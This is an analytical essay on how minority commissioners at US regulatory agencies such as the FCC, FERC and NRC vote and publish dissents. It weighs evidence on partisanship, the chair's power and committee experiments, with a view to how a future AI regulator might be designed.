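# Minority dissents on regulatory commissions, and whether an AI regulator should be a commission

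## How a commission votes and how a dissent is published

Commissions run many of the agencies that regulate American business. Each commission has several members, usually five, and decides by majority vote. Among these agencies, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversee financial markets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity and gas, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces antitrust and consumer law. At other regulators, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a single administrator decides. Congress will have to choose between these two designs if it creates a regulator for artificial intelligence.

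A commissioner who loses a vote can publish a dissent, a signed statement of the reasons for voting no. Commissioners also write concurrences, in which they accept the result but add their own reasons or reservations. Both are called separate statements. The practice of writing them came from the courts. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railroads, and that same year Commissioner William Morrison, an attorney by training, objected to one of its orders with the words "I dissent from the views of my associates."

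Jacobs (2017), in *Administrative Dissents*, a study of the practice at FERC, the NRC and the FCC, finds later dissents from rules stranger than the earliest dissents. Morrison was dissenting from a decision in a particular case, much as a judge might. A rule is closer to a statute, and Congress does not print the objections of its outvoted members at the end of a law. When Marshall Breger and Gary Edles surveyed the agencies in 2000, however, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the National Credit Union Administration allowed no separate opinions.

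### The members and the chair

The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them for fixed terms that end in different years. The U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal* section gave the first five FTC members terms of three, four, five, six and seven years from September 1914, and their successors seven years each, so that the seats would come open one at a time. CFTC terms last five years. Commissioners used to be protected from removal during their terms except for cause, such as neglect of duty, but since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can fire FTC commissioners, and probably most others, at will.

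Most of these statutes also require partisan balance by allowing no more than three of the five members to belong to one party. Congress has written such limits for over a century, according to *Joining the Party* (2025), a chapter on parties and the Constitution. The Federal Election Commission is unusual because it has six voting members and allows no more than three from one party.

The cap limits the larger party's seats but doesn't reserve any for the smaller one. Presidents usually nominate people whom the other party recommends, but nothing stops a president from leaving those seats empty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Wall Street Regulators Set to Enter Rare GOP-Only Era*. An empty seat doesn't necessarily stop the agency either, since the U.S. Code's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1996) section lets the remaining members exercise all the commission's powers.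 In April 2026 the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, was its only member, and he told a House committee that rulemaking could not slow down while seats were vacant, according to the Washington Examiner's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig vows to continue financial rulemaking despite vacancies* (2026). That November, President Trump nominated people for two CFTC seats and two SEC seats, including the first Democrats he had chosen for either agency in his second term, according to Almazora (2026), in *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC’s empty commission seats*.

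Other commissions need a quorum, a minimum number of members, before they can act. FERC's quorum is three. A commission with an even number of members can also deadlock, or tie. At the NRC, a 2–2 vote generally means the commission denies the request before it.

The president usually picks one commissioner as chair. The CFTC's chair serves in that post at the president's pleasure and alone supervises the staff and spends the money, within priorities and budgets that the full commission approves. Phillips's *Rulemakings at Multimember Agencies*, which draws on his study of the statutes behind 82 such agencies, reports that at most of them the chair decides which items come to a vote and which projects the staff work on. An ordinary commissioner often has between one and five personal aides, and sometimes none, so the chair starts every negotiation with far more information. Minority commissioners,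 those outside the majority party, still have some tools besides the vote. *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies*, a defense of the commission form by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, lists several, including requesting staff analysis, asking awkward questions at open meetings and giving Congress a second account of events.

### Talking in pairs, voting on paper

In 1976, Congress made it difficult for the members of a five-person commission to sit down together and argue out a decision when it passed the Government in the Sunshine Act. The act covers about 50 agencies, according to *Government in the Sunshine Act*, an overview by ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, members hold a meeting whenever enough of them to act for the agency deliberate together and their deliberations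 determine or result in official business. They must open the meeting to the public and announce it a week ahead, unless a majority votes for shorter notice.

An agency can close a meeting under ten exemptions, which cover matters such as trade secrets, law-enforcement files and the agency's own lawsuits. A majority of the whole membership must vote on the record to close the meeting, and the agency must publish each member's vote within a day.

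At FERC, where three members make a quorum, two commissioners may therefore talk privately about a pending rule, but a third may not join them. They work around this by talking in pairs and sending their aides to meet. It is unclear how much the Act hinders them. One former FERC commissioner told Jacobs that it was not a serious limit, while other current and former officials called it a considerable constraint on dialogue and compromise. The NRC allows itself a little more room. Its August procedures (NRC 2026) include a form for recording "non-Sunshine Act discussions" among three or more commissioners, a category based on a 1985 rule change. The penalties for violating the Act are mild. Someone who sues under the Act alone can win the release of a transcript or an order against future violations, but cannot have the agency's decision set aside.

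The same arithmetic gives commissions a reason to vote in writing. In a notation vote, each commissioner marks a ballot separately, without a meeting. The FCC casts some votes electronically and others in open session. The NRC does most of its business on paper, but the law requires commissioners to vote on final rules in one another's presence. For those rules, the NRC collects written votes first and then holds a short public session, called an "affirmation", to make them formal.

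### One rule from draft to court

The licensing criteria that the NRC adopted in 2001 for a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, began as a staff draft, as most federal rules do. Commissioners first vote on whether to publish a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and ask for public comment. A commissioner in the minority can dissent at this stage. When FERC proposed a rule in 2011 on paying fast-responding resources in wholesale power markets, Commissioner Marc Spitzer dissented in part, arguing that the record was too thin and that the majority should have started with a general inquiry. Opponents of a proposal can use the arguments from such a dissent in their comments, which become part of the record that a court later reads.

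After the comment period, the staff revise the draft and send it back for the final vote. Under the NRC's *Voting* (2016), a chapter of its internal procedures, each commissioner receives a vote sheet with four choices (approve, disapprove, abstain, not participating) and space for comments and proposed edits. The secretary generally allowed 60 business days for a final rule under these procedures, compared with 10 for an ordinary paper. As soon as a commissioner's office registers a vote, the system e-mails it to the other offices, so colleagues who have not yet voted can read any objections and change their minds.

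All four commissioners then in office wrote comments on the Yucca Mountain draft, which by law had to include radiation standards set by the EPA. Chairman Richard Meserve and Commissioners Greta Dicus and Jeffrey Merrifield approved the draft but noted that they thought those standards unnecessary to protect public health. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan called the EPA's groundwater limit "nonsensical", because people receive more radiation than it permitted by living in a brick house or eating bananas, and he hoped the courts would strike it down. These were separate statements rather than dissents, because the commissioners were objecting to another agency's standards.

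After the vote, the secretary drafts a memorandum that contains only the decisions a majority supports. Minority suggestions that do not conflict with those decisions go into an attachment. A commissioner who wants a dissent printed with the rule must say so when responding to this draft. The other commissioners then get three business days, instead of the usual two, to respond to a new version of the memorandum, and they may also write a reply for publication. Commissioners must share their views on a matter scheduled for the public session with colleagues at least three business days beforehand, and a majority can postpone the session if it wants more time to amend the rule or respond. A commissioner who loses the vote may still ask for reconsideration, but the decision stands in the meantime unless a majority suspends it.

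That slower schedule no longer applies to much of the NRC's current work. For 17 final rules that carry out President Trump's 2025 order to reform the agency, the NRC's *Alternate Rulemaking Procedures for Finalizing Executive Order 14300 Rulemakings* (2026) set voting periods of 10 or 15 business days. Commissioners can get one two-day extension, and any further extension needs a majority. They no longer get an extra day to answer a colleague's separate views. Significant rules also go through the White House office that reviews regulations before the commission completes its affirmation. Commissioners can still dissent, but one in the minority, with a handful of aides, has far less time to write a dissent that a court or a later commission would find useful.

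After publication, people whom the rule harms can ask a court to vacate (cancel) it. Opponents of the Yucca Mountain standards did so. In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the groundwater limit, to McGaffigan's disappointment, but vacated the part of both agencies' rules that required a demonstration of safety for only 10,000 years.

Much of this litigation involves arbitrary-and-capricious review, which takes its name from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Judges applying it do not ask whether they would have written the same rule. The standard account is the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, on the repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Under *State Farm*, a rule fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider,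 entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs against the evidence before it, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of view or a product of expertise. The car-safety agency lost partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. Courts judge the reasons the agency gave at the time, as Phillips stresses, so lawyers cannot repair an inadequate explanation afterwards. Public Knowledge overstates the duty when it says that an agency must address every issue in the record, since the test covers only important ones. A dissent published alongside the rule makes it hard for the majority to claim that it was unaware of a problem the dissenter described.

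### Where to find a dissent

Agencies differ in whether the majority can read a dissent before it votes. Jacobs found no written rules on this at FERC and reconstructed the process from interviews. Commissioners there do not circulate written views early. They or their staff signal disagreement at meetings on the draft, and bargaining can go on until the morning of the vote. Each commissioner then usually makes some remarks in open session. The agency holds back the final order while the dissenters write, so the majority votes before it sees the full text. FERC publishes the finished statement at the end of the order, on its website and in the Federal Register.

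NRC practice is nearly the reverse. The agency has detailed written rules, even for the colored bands on its internal papers, and commissioners see one another's objections on the vote sheets before the result is final. The secretary then releases the sheets as a voting record, unless the agency withholds the underlying paper. The NRC's *Commission Voting Records* page goes back to 1997. A commissioner can release a vote before the official record comes out. For example, the NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2025 Commission Papers* lists Commissioner Hanson's vote on lengthening resident inspectors' tours under June 12, 2025, and the full record on the same paper under September 16.

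The FCC falls somewhere between the two. Its internal guidelines are neither binding nor public. The voting form has a box for commissioners who plan to write separately. Once voting is complete, they e-mail their statements to one another, and do so again if anyone makes changes in reply. An FCC insider told Jacobs that the drafts circulated before the vote don't always show who asked for which change, and that the majority need not respond to a minority commissioner's proposals. The agency prints dissents with the order in its official reporter, the FCC Record, where they may be hard to find. Commissioner Ajit Pai's dissent from the 2015 net neutrality order, for example, comes some 300 pages in.

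A 1992 statute requires the CFTC to publish any commissioner's dissent or concurrence in full with the rule, order or interpretation it concerns. The agency has also kept a web page of each commissioner's statements. *Commissioner Jill E. Sommers*, for example, lists a joint dissent with Scott O'Malia from August 2012. SEC commissioners post their dissents as statements on the agency's website, and some dissents are also published with the rule. When the SEC overhauled its stock-trading rules in 2005, the Federal Register included the joint dissent of Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins.

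These differences affect any count of dissents. The NRC prints separate views in the middle of a Federal Register notice, just before the routine compliance statements, and Jacobs found none in its rulemaking documents after 1993. But the agency left all four commissioners' comments on Yucca Mountain out of the published rule, and those comments are in the voting record.

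## How often commissioners dissent, and whether party explains it

Jacobs searched about forty years of rulemaking documents at FERC and the NRC for separate statements, starting when each agency took its current name in the 1970s. At FERC, the share of documents with a separate statement rose about 24-fold, from 0.28 percent between 1977 and 1985 to 6.7 percent between 2005 and 2014. She counted each document once, however many commissioners wrote separately. Because she included concurrences, the figures overstate how often anyone voted against a rule.

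Rules are a small part of FERC's work, since it issues thousands of orders a year. Across all its decisions, the dissent rate rose less and earlier. It was 1.44 percent up to 1984, reached about 4 percent between 1985 and 1995, and was about 3.25 percent from 2005 to 2014. Judges on the federal appeals court in Washington dissented at a similar rate, about 3 percent, between 1998 and 2009.

NRC commissioners published only 21 separate statements with rulemaking documents in the whole period, and 13 were full or partial dissents. James Asselstine, who served from 1982 to 1987, wrote seven of the 21. In 1986, for example, he dissented from a policy statement on advanced reactors because he thought it did too little for public safety and continued a long habit of deferring to industry. Because the totals are so small, one commissioner can account for most of a decade's dissents.

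In a 2007 working paper, Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, measured how often members of eight commissions dissented or concurred over each agency's lifetime. The FCC had the highest rate, FERC was near the top, and the NRC was near the bottom. Jacobs used the paper to choose her cases.

### Routine orders and contested ones

A dissent rate of a few percent is hard to interpret unless we know what the commission voted on. Suppose a commission decides 1,000 matters in a year, and 950 of them are license transfers and fee schedules that nobody disputes. If it splits on 25 of the other 50, its dissent rate is 2.5 percent, but its members disagree on half of the decisions that were in doubt.

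The best-known FCC dataset, from Brown and Candeub's *Partisans & Partisan Commissions* (2010), covers every vote on more than 8,000 final FCC orders from 1977 to 2003. The great majority of the orders were unanimous, but Jacobs points out that many were routine matters unlikely to interest a commissioner. Brown and Candeub also left out dissents from proposed rules, because nobody can challenge a proposal in court.

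Adam Candeub and Eric Hunnicutt found that FCC chairs dissented or concurred in 119 of 9,279 orders, or 1.3 percent, according to Jacobs. The low rate isn't surprising, because chairs have little reason to schedule an order they oppose.

The reported share of unanimous votes can vary widely depending on which votes are counted. Tom Wheeler, a Democrat, led the FCC from 2013 to 2017. In Next TV's *Pai*, an article on Commissioner Ajit Pai's complaints about partisan rancor, an FCC spokesperson said that 88 percent of the votes in Wheeler's first two years were unanimous. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Partisan FCC*, the economist Scott Wallsten put the unanimous share under Wheeler at 47 percent. He found that 26 percent of votes on orders split along party lines, with the three Democrats outvoting the two Republicans. Both figures for the unanimous share may be correct. The uncontroversial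 orders that Wallsten mentions come from the monthly open meetings, but the FCC also votes on items by circulating them among the commissioners' offices, so the spokesperson may have been counting a larger set with more routine items.

Wallsten's comparison with earlier chairs has a similar weakness, which he admits. Going back to 1994, he found that about 8 percent of votes split by party under Democratic chairs and 4 percent under Republican ones. But for those years he counted only the orders that each chair had listed as "major" on leaving office, while for Wheeler he counted all orders. Departing chairs may have left embarrassing splits off their lists, which would understate past party-line voting. On the other hand, major orders should split the parties more often than orders in general, which would overstate it. The increase in party-line voting is therefore probably real, but its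 size is uncertain.

### Party and personality at the FCC

Brown and Candeub also tried to separate the influence of party from that of the individual. Their regression estimated how likely a commissioner is to approve, concur, dissent in part or dissent in full when the chair votes yes. Commissioners from the chair's party approved 95.8 percent of the time, and those from the other party 92.1 percent. They then looked at four commissioners who had each served under chairs of both parties. The table gives the estimated chance that each would approve an order the chair supported, excluding disputes over the regional telephone companies created by the breakup of AT&T.

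| Commissioner | Chair from own party | Chair from other party | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commissioners | 95.8% | 92.1% | 3.7 |
| Andrew Barrett (Republican) | 97.5% | 96.8% | 0.7 |
| Ervin Duggan (Democrat) | 97.6% | 97.0% | 0.6 |
| Harold Furchtgott-Roth (Republican) | 88.4% | 82.7% | 5.7 |
| Benjamin Hooks (Democrat) | 79.0% | 73.2% | 5.8 |

Under a Republican chair, the two Democrats in the table differed by almost 24 points, about six times the average gap between the parties. Brown and Candeub concluded that commissioners' ambitions, constituencies and temperaments often matter more than their party.

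The comparison is biased toward that conclusion because it sets the distance between two extreme individuals against an average for everyone. Hooks left the FCC in July 1977, at the start of the period, so the estimates for him rest on few votes. The party gap looks small in percentage points mainly because nearly all commissioners approve nearly everything.

Party matters more in the estimates for full dissents. Under Reed Hundt, a Democrat who was chair from 1993 to 1997, a Republican commissioner had a 0.5 percent chance of dissenting from an order Hundt supported, against 0.2 percent for a Democrat. Under Michael Powell, a Republican who was chair from 2001 to 2005, the figures were 3.3 percent for a Democrat and 1.3 percent for a Republican. In both periods, commissioners from outside the chair's party were about two and a half times as likely to dissent as those from within it, even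 though dissent was more than six times as common under Powell. Such small, rounded figures are weak evidence, but they fit an account in which the chair and the agenda set the overall level of conflict and party affects who dissents.

That account also makes it easier to reconcile Brown and Candeub with Ho, who called the effect of commissioners' ideology on FCC votes "profound". Ho analyzed 94,693 votes by 46 commissioners from 1965 to 2006 and found that party strongly predicted votes even after controlling for the appointing president's party. Democrats appointed by Republican presidents still tended to vote like Democrats.

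Party also came to matter more over time. In disputes involving the regional telephone companies, Brown and Candeub found that the gap in approval between the chair's party and the other party grew from 4.0 points before 1997 to 7.3 points afterwards. They attribute much of this increase to a change in the Senate around 1997, when each party's leaders began choosing the nominees for their own party's seats and the Senate confirmed them in packages. Previously, presidents had looked for people both parties could accept. But Congress had also just passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which left the FCC with some of the most contentious rules in its history. The two changes came so close together that their effects can't be separated in these data.

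Brown and Candeub's finding on size has the same problem. The FCC had seven members until the 1980s, and in the telephone disputes the party gap in approval was 11.2 points on the larger commission and 6.6 on the five-member one. They suggest that dissenters find allies more easily in a larger group, just as larger juries deadlock more often. But all of the seven-member commission's votes came from the earlier years.

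### Whether minority commissioners are real opponents

A commissioner's party predicts their votes only if they hold that party's views. Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not So Independent Agencies*, raised the possibility that presidents get around partisan-balance requirements by appointing "turncoats", such as a Republican who mostly agrees with Democrats. A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee had already complained that neither Republican nor Democratic presidents had filled the other party's seats with "honest-to-God" members of that party.

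Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested this on appointments to 23 agencies from 1979 to 2014. They estimated appointees' ideology with a database that scores donors from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative) based on who received their personal campaign donations, and found scores for 578 of 722 appointees. They then compared the appointees presidents chose from their own party with those they chose from the other party.

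The partisan-balance requirements had at most a modest effect until the early 1990s. Jimmy Carter often chose moderate Republicans, and Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush often chose centrist or conservative Democrats. The effect was much stronger from the mid-1990s. Bill Clinton and Barack Obama tended to appoint quite conservative Republicans, and George W. Bush tended to appoint quite liberal Democrats.

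Feinstein and Hemel considered two explanations. One is that as liberals gathered in the Democratic Party and conservatives in the Republican Party, presidents had few qualified candidates left from the other party who shared their views. The other is that the Senate insisted on genuine opponents. They reasoned that the second explanation would make the effect strongest when the opposing party controls the Senate. They found no such pattern, so they favor the first explanation. But their test doesn't fully rule out the second. If presidents let the other party's Senate leader recommend nominees regardless of which party holds the majority, as has often been the custom, the Senate would influence appointments under both united and divided government.

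Donations show what kind of person holds a minority seat, but not how that person votes, and Feinstein and Hemel don't claim that ideologically mixed commissions make better decisions. But their result affects how to read a dissent. A Republican commissioner who objected to a Democratic majority's rule in 1979 might have been someone the president chose for agreeing with him, so the objection would have been more surprising than the same one in 2010.

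Minority commissioners, like other members without the chair, also serve for less time than they used to. Feinstein and Zaring's *Disappearing Commissioners* (2024) examined 684 commissioners at eleven agencies and found that the average tenure of non-chair members fell from 6.0 years in the 1980s to 3.9 in the 2010s. Feinstein and Zaring suspect that the growing power of chairs is one reason, and they describe commissions where party-line votes have replaced deliberation. They also warn that shorter service may make dissents less useful as signals to outsiders.

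### Why FERC and the NRC look less partisan

Jacobs found that votes at FERC did not split cleanly by party. Ten commissioners, six Democrats and four Republicans, each wrote more than three separate statements in rulemakings. That mix is weak evidence on its own, since each party spent years in the minority and its members could have dissented only then. The individual cases are better evidence. Cheryl LaFleur, a Democrat, dissented in part from two rules in 2012, when Democrats held the majority, because she wanted to leave regional electricity markets more freedom. Philip Moeller, a Republican, had made a similar argument the year before. John Norris, another Democrat serving under a Democratic majority, dissented from an order on reliability standards because he thought the commission had given too little weight to their cost to consumers.

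Jacobs sorts such disagreements into three kinds, over national or regional rules, federal or state authority, and the interests of energy producers or consumers. None of these closely matches party divisions. Much of the work is also technical, and former commissioner Marc Spitzer has said that 99.9 percent of it is neither very controversial nor very partisan. But Jacobs's counts end in 2014, before the arguments between Republicans and Democrats on the commission during the first Trump administration. One of the Democrats was Richard Glick, who was the Democrats' general counsel on the Senate energy committee when he was nominated in 2017. Feinstein and Hemel's *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)* gives his nomination as an example of a genuine opponent being chosen.

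Jacobs takes the rarity of separate statements at the NRC as a sign that partisanship is largely absent there. The inference is weak because her count leaves out the vote sheets on which commissioners record their objections. The dispute over Yucca Mountain is stronger evidence for her view. Gregory Jaczko, who became chair in 2009, had worked for Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, the project's leading opponent, and critics called his appointment political. Yet some of the strongest support for continuing work on the project came from William Magwood, a fellow Democrat on the commission.

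A commission's customs may matter as much as the subject matter. An FCC insider told Jacobs that minority-party members saw no downside to dissenting, while majority members hesitated to oppose their own chair. With those habits, almost any disagreement that reaches the public will look partisan.

### Votes the chair never calls

Dissent rates measure open disagreement over the items a chair chooses to put to a vote. They leave out objections settled by bargaining and proposals the chair dropped for lack of votes. The FCC's record from 2021 to 2023 shows how much these omissions can matter.

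From December 2021 to September 2023, the FCC had two Democrats and two Republicans, and nearly all the votes at its monthly meetings were unanimous, according to Communications Daily's *SCOTUS' Major Questions Doctrine Seen Driving Increased Dissent Votes at FCC*. Then Anna Gomez joined as the third Democrat. By the end of 2023, the two Republicans, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, had dissented on net neutrality, Wi-Fi on school buses, digital discrimination, data breaches and media ownership, though most votes were still unanimous. Carr and Simington had served throughout, but the chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, no longer needed either of their votes to pass a rule, so the increase in dissents alone doesn't show that the members had become more polarized.

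Their arguments changed less than their opportunities to make them. Both often said that the FCC lacked legal authority, and Carr invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court requires agencies to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner at the FTC, used the doctrine in January 2023 against a proposed ban on noncompete clauses. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told Communications Daily that each party tends to question an agency's authority when the other holds the majority.

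For *Measuring Agency Preferences* (2010), Ho asked 246 telecommunications experts to rate the regulatory philosophies of FCC commissioners, and 78 responded. Their ratings mostly matched the positions he had calculated from votes, but differed in a systematic way. The differences may reflect the chair's power over the agenda, which votes don't show, but Ho could not rule out that experts credit or blame the chair for whatever the commission does.

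Kevin Martin, a Republican, chaired the FCC until 2009. The Democratic staff of a House committee accused him of withholding data for a report on video competition from the other commissioners until 7 p.m. the night before the public vote. Martin replied that he had followed the same procedures as FCC chairs over the previous fifteen years. A yes vote from a commissioner who gets the evidence that late counts toward unanimity just as much as one from a commissioner who had weeks to study it.

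## What a threatened dissent changes before the vote

A commissioner who expects to lose can still bargain over the text, and Jacobs identifies two levers for doing so. One is the vote itself, which gives leverage only if the chair lacks a majority without it. The other is the threat to disagree in public, which can work even when the chair has votes to spare. A dissent embarrasses colleagues for longer than a speech does because it stays attached to the rule and enters the record that a court reads. Jacobs also argues that these levers can improve rules, which is harder to show than that they change them.

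### A chair with three votes, and a chair with two

In this example, a safety rule's strictness runs from 0, which is current law, to 10. The chair of a five-member commission and her two party colleagues want 10. Of the two minority commissioners, Adams would choose 4 and Baker 2. Each member votes for a proposal only if it is closer to their own choice than current law is. Adams will therefore support anything below 8, and Baker anything below 4.

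With three sure votes, the chair can pass a rule of 10 without the other two, so Adams's only threat is to publish a dissent. Suppose the chair would give up one point of strictness to avoid a well-argued dissent, because she fears it would help the rule's opponents in court. She could offer 9 in return for his silence. Adams would rather have 9 than 10, but he thinks both are worse than current law, and he may well prefer to tell the public so. The most likely result is a rule of 10, a 3–2 vote and a dissent, although the chair may work harder on her explanation of the rule.

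Suppose that one of her colleagues has left and the seat is still empty. Without a minority vote she would get a 2–2 tie, which defeats the rule. She needs Adams, who will accept a stricter rule than Baker will. Because she writes the proposal, she can offer him 7.9, which he likes only slightly better than current law. He can get more if he convinces her that he would turn that down. She prefers any rule to none, so he might push her down as far as 4, his first choice. The minority has gained between two and six points, compared with at most one before. Much depends on which of them can wait longer. If the chair expects the Senate to fill the seat soon, she has little reason to go below 7.9.

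Feinstein and Zaring describe agenda control similarly. The chair can draft the proposal closest to what she wants that the median commissioner still prefers to the status quo. If Adams opposed every possible rule, the chair would have nothing to offer him and would probably drop the item, so nobody would write a dissent. This may partly explain why the FCC was nearly unanimous while it had two members from each party.

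In the example, the bargain with Adams improves the result if 4 is the best rule and makes it worse if 10 is best. A commissioner whose vote is needed has power whether their reasons are good or bad. The power of a threatened dissent depends more on the reasons, because a weak dissent embarrasses nobody. If either kind of power improves rules by improving the reasoning, it is more likely to be the threat to dissent.

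### What a draft dissent adds

Jacobs argues that a written draft does more than a spoken warning because a commissioner who writes one probably means to publish it, and because colleagues find specific objections harder to ignore on paper. Much of her support comes from judges. Ruth Bader Ginsburg said that Antonin Scalia's opinions challenged her to match his best efforts. Marsha Berzon, a federal appeals judge, likens separate opinions to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "adversarial collaboration", in which people have to grapple with opposing views and so correct some of their own biases. But these judges are praising a custom of their own profession, and they write their opinions themselves or with a few clerks, while a commission majority usually defends a text that the agency's staff drafted for the chair.

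Suppose a commissioner circulates a draft dissent pointing out that the staff left small firms out of their cost estimate. The majority could exempt small firms, redo the estimate, which might change the rule, or add a paragraph calling the extra cost modest. Adding the paragraph is by far the easiest response, and it gives the rule some protection because some courts fault a majority for failing to answer a dissent. A draft dissent can therefore make a rule harder to overturn without making it any better. This gives a commissioner who hopes a court will vacate the rule a reason to hold back the best objection until after the vote.

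Timing limits the effect too. NRC commissioners can read one another's objections before the result is final, but FCC commissioners exchange their statements after they have voted. An FCC insider told Jacobs that the final document usually includes edits from majority commissioners and usually leaves out those from minority commissioners, because the majority expects the minority to vote no and write separately whatever the majority does. Jacobs accepts that, if this is true, separate statements lose many of their benefits for the substance of decisions. A commissioner who dissents out of habit has little to bargain with, since colleagues won't make concessions if they expect a dissent anyway.

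Cases in which a draft dissent changed a rule are hard to document, partly because a commissioner who gets the change has less to dissent from. Published dissents are therefore mostly the ones that failed to persuade. To trace an effect, a researcher would need the earlier text, the objection and the later text. The NRC comes closest to supplying all three, because its vote sheets include commissioners' proposed edits. Even at the NRC, some objections cannot change the rule. Commissioner McGaffigan attacked the EPA's groundwater limit, for example, but the NRC was bound to adopt it.

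### The missing measure of a good rule

Even a full set of drafts would show only that the text had changed, not whether the rule had improved. Researchers have no accepted measure of a rule's quality, and people who disagree about a rule often disagree about what it should achieve. Researchers instead use proxies, such as whether the rule survives in court, how long it lasts before a later commission repeals it, how thorough its cost-benefit analysis is, and how far the final text moved from the proposal.

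Each proxy can mislead. Courts review only the rules that somebody challenges, and they mainly examine the agency's authority and explanation. A rule may last because it works or because nobody cares enough to repeal it. A thorough analysis can support a poor choice, and a rule's text can change a lot for the worse. Party further complicates the comparison. Commissioners dissent most from contentious rules, which also attract lawsuits and later repeal, so simply comparing rules with and without dissents would make dissents look harmful.

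Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by giving players a score. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) compares decisions by groups and by individuals this way. Alan Blinder had been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, where a committee sets interest rates, and left thinking that committees were slow to act.

### Committees in the laboratory

In the first game, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that was half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70–30 in favor of one color, and players had to say which. They earned 60 points for a correct answer and lost a point for each draw after the change. In the second game, players set interest rates in a simulated economy for twenty quarters and tried to keep unemployment at 5 percent and inflation at 2 percent after a shock whose timing and direction they didn't know. Princeton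 students played both games alone and in groups of five. The groups discussed their choices freely and decided by majority vote in some rounds and unanimously in others.

For *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005), Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot ran a similar interest-rate game at the London School of Economics. The five members of each committee voted at separate computers, and the software applied the median vote.

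| Game | Players | Average score alone | Average score in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn (Blinder and Morgan) | 100 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| Interest rates (Blinder and Morgan) | 100 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Interest rates (Lombardelli and colleagues) | 170 | 41 | 68 |

The gain looks much larger in London, partly because that game deducted four times as many points for the same miss. The London average for individuals also includes their poor first attempts. When the students played alone again at the end, they averaged 51, still 17 points below the committees.

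At Princeton, groups also needed no more data than individuals before acting. The groups' first change in interest rates went the wrong way 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.7 percent for individuals. This gives some experimental support for having several decision-makers rather than one, at least when they share a goal.

The support for dissent is weaker. Lombardelli and colleagues found that part of the committees' advantage came from majority voting, which cancels the erratic choices of one or two bad players. They attribute the rest to members learning from one another's votes. Committees that could talk averaged 67 and committees that had to stay silent averaged 69, which is not a significant difference. This weakens the case for written dissents, since a dissent is an explanation and the committees that exchanged no explanations did just as well. Lombardelli and colleagues expect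 discussion to matter more in real policymaking, where the problems are more complex.

In Blinder and Morgan's games at Princeton, hardly anyone kept disagreeing. Once three or four players agreed, the others almost always went along immediately, even when a majority was enough to decide. Blinder and Morgan could barely tell by watching which voting rule was in force. The games therefore show the value of pooling judgments but offer little evidence about a member who keeps objecting.

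Older work in psychology comes closer to that question. Lombardelli and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Hall, in which the groups that did best on complex tasks were often the ones that agreed least at the start. They also cite Irving Janis's 1972 study of American foreign policy, in which Janis found that a close-knit group under a strong leader could reach decisions that most of its members didn't agree with, especially when time was short. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking in the rest of the group than people told to play devil's advocate. This bears on the choice between a commission and a single administrator, because an aide whom an administrator orders to argue the other side may not believe it.

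These results only partly apply to commissions. The players in the interest-rate games all had the same goal and quickly learned how each choice had turned out. Commissioners may wait years for evidence about a rule and then disagree about what counts as success. Majority voting also corrects errors only when members make different ones. If three members of one party on a five-member commission share a mistake, the median vote will include it, even if the other two judged well.

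Nemeth's result is ambiguous for the same reason. A minority commissioner usually believes the dissent, but if it follows the party's familiar position, colleagues may discount it as they would a devil's advocate's. The 1999 study of strategy teams at American hospitals that Jacobs cites points the same way. Disagreement brought out information and exposed bad assumptions, but the benefit depended on loyalty and competence within the team. Commissioners of opposite parties may respect one another's competence without assuming much loyalty. The experiments are therefore a better guide to technical disputes, such as how often a valve will fail, than to whether an agency should regulate at all.

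### What the chair controls

Blinder and Morgan (2008) later tested whether groups do better with a leader, in *Leadership in Groups*. They had 252 Berkeley students play the interest-rate game in groups of four or eight. In about half of the groups, the student who had scored highest when playing alone became the leader. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double for the group's score. Groups with leaders did no better than groups without them.

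A commission chair who controls the staff and the agenda has much more power than those leaders had. Phillips, in *Commission Chairs*, finds such a chair at 49 of 82 federal commissions, including nearly all those that regulate private business. In December 2021, the three Democrats who formed the majority on the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, wanted to ask the public for information about bank mergers. The Republican chair, Jelena McWilliams, opposed them. The staff answered to her, and the agency's general counsel refused to let the request appear in the Federal Register. McWilliams announced her resignation at the end of the month. The following July, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the chair could not stop a majority from making decisions, but it didn't say how the majority could force a vote.

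Such open defiance of a chair is so rare that it makes national news, according to *The Inadvertent Creation of Strong-Chair Commissions* (Phillips 2024), which uses this dispute as an example. Phillips notes that commissioners can retaliate by voting against the chair's priorities until she schedules theirs, but he objects that they might then have to oppose rules they support. The tactic works for minority members only when the chair needs their votes, as she needed Adams's.

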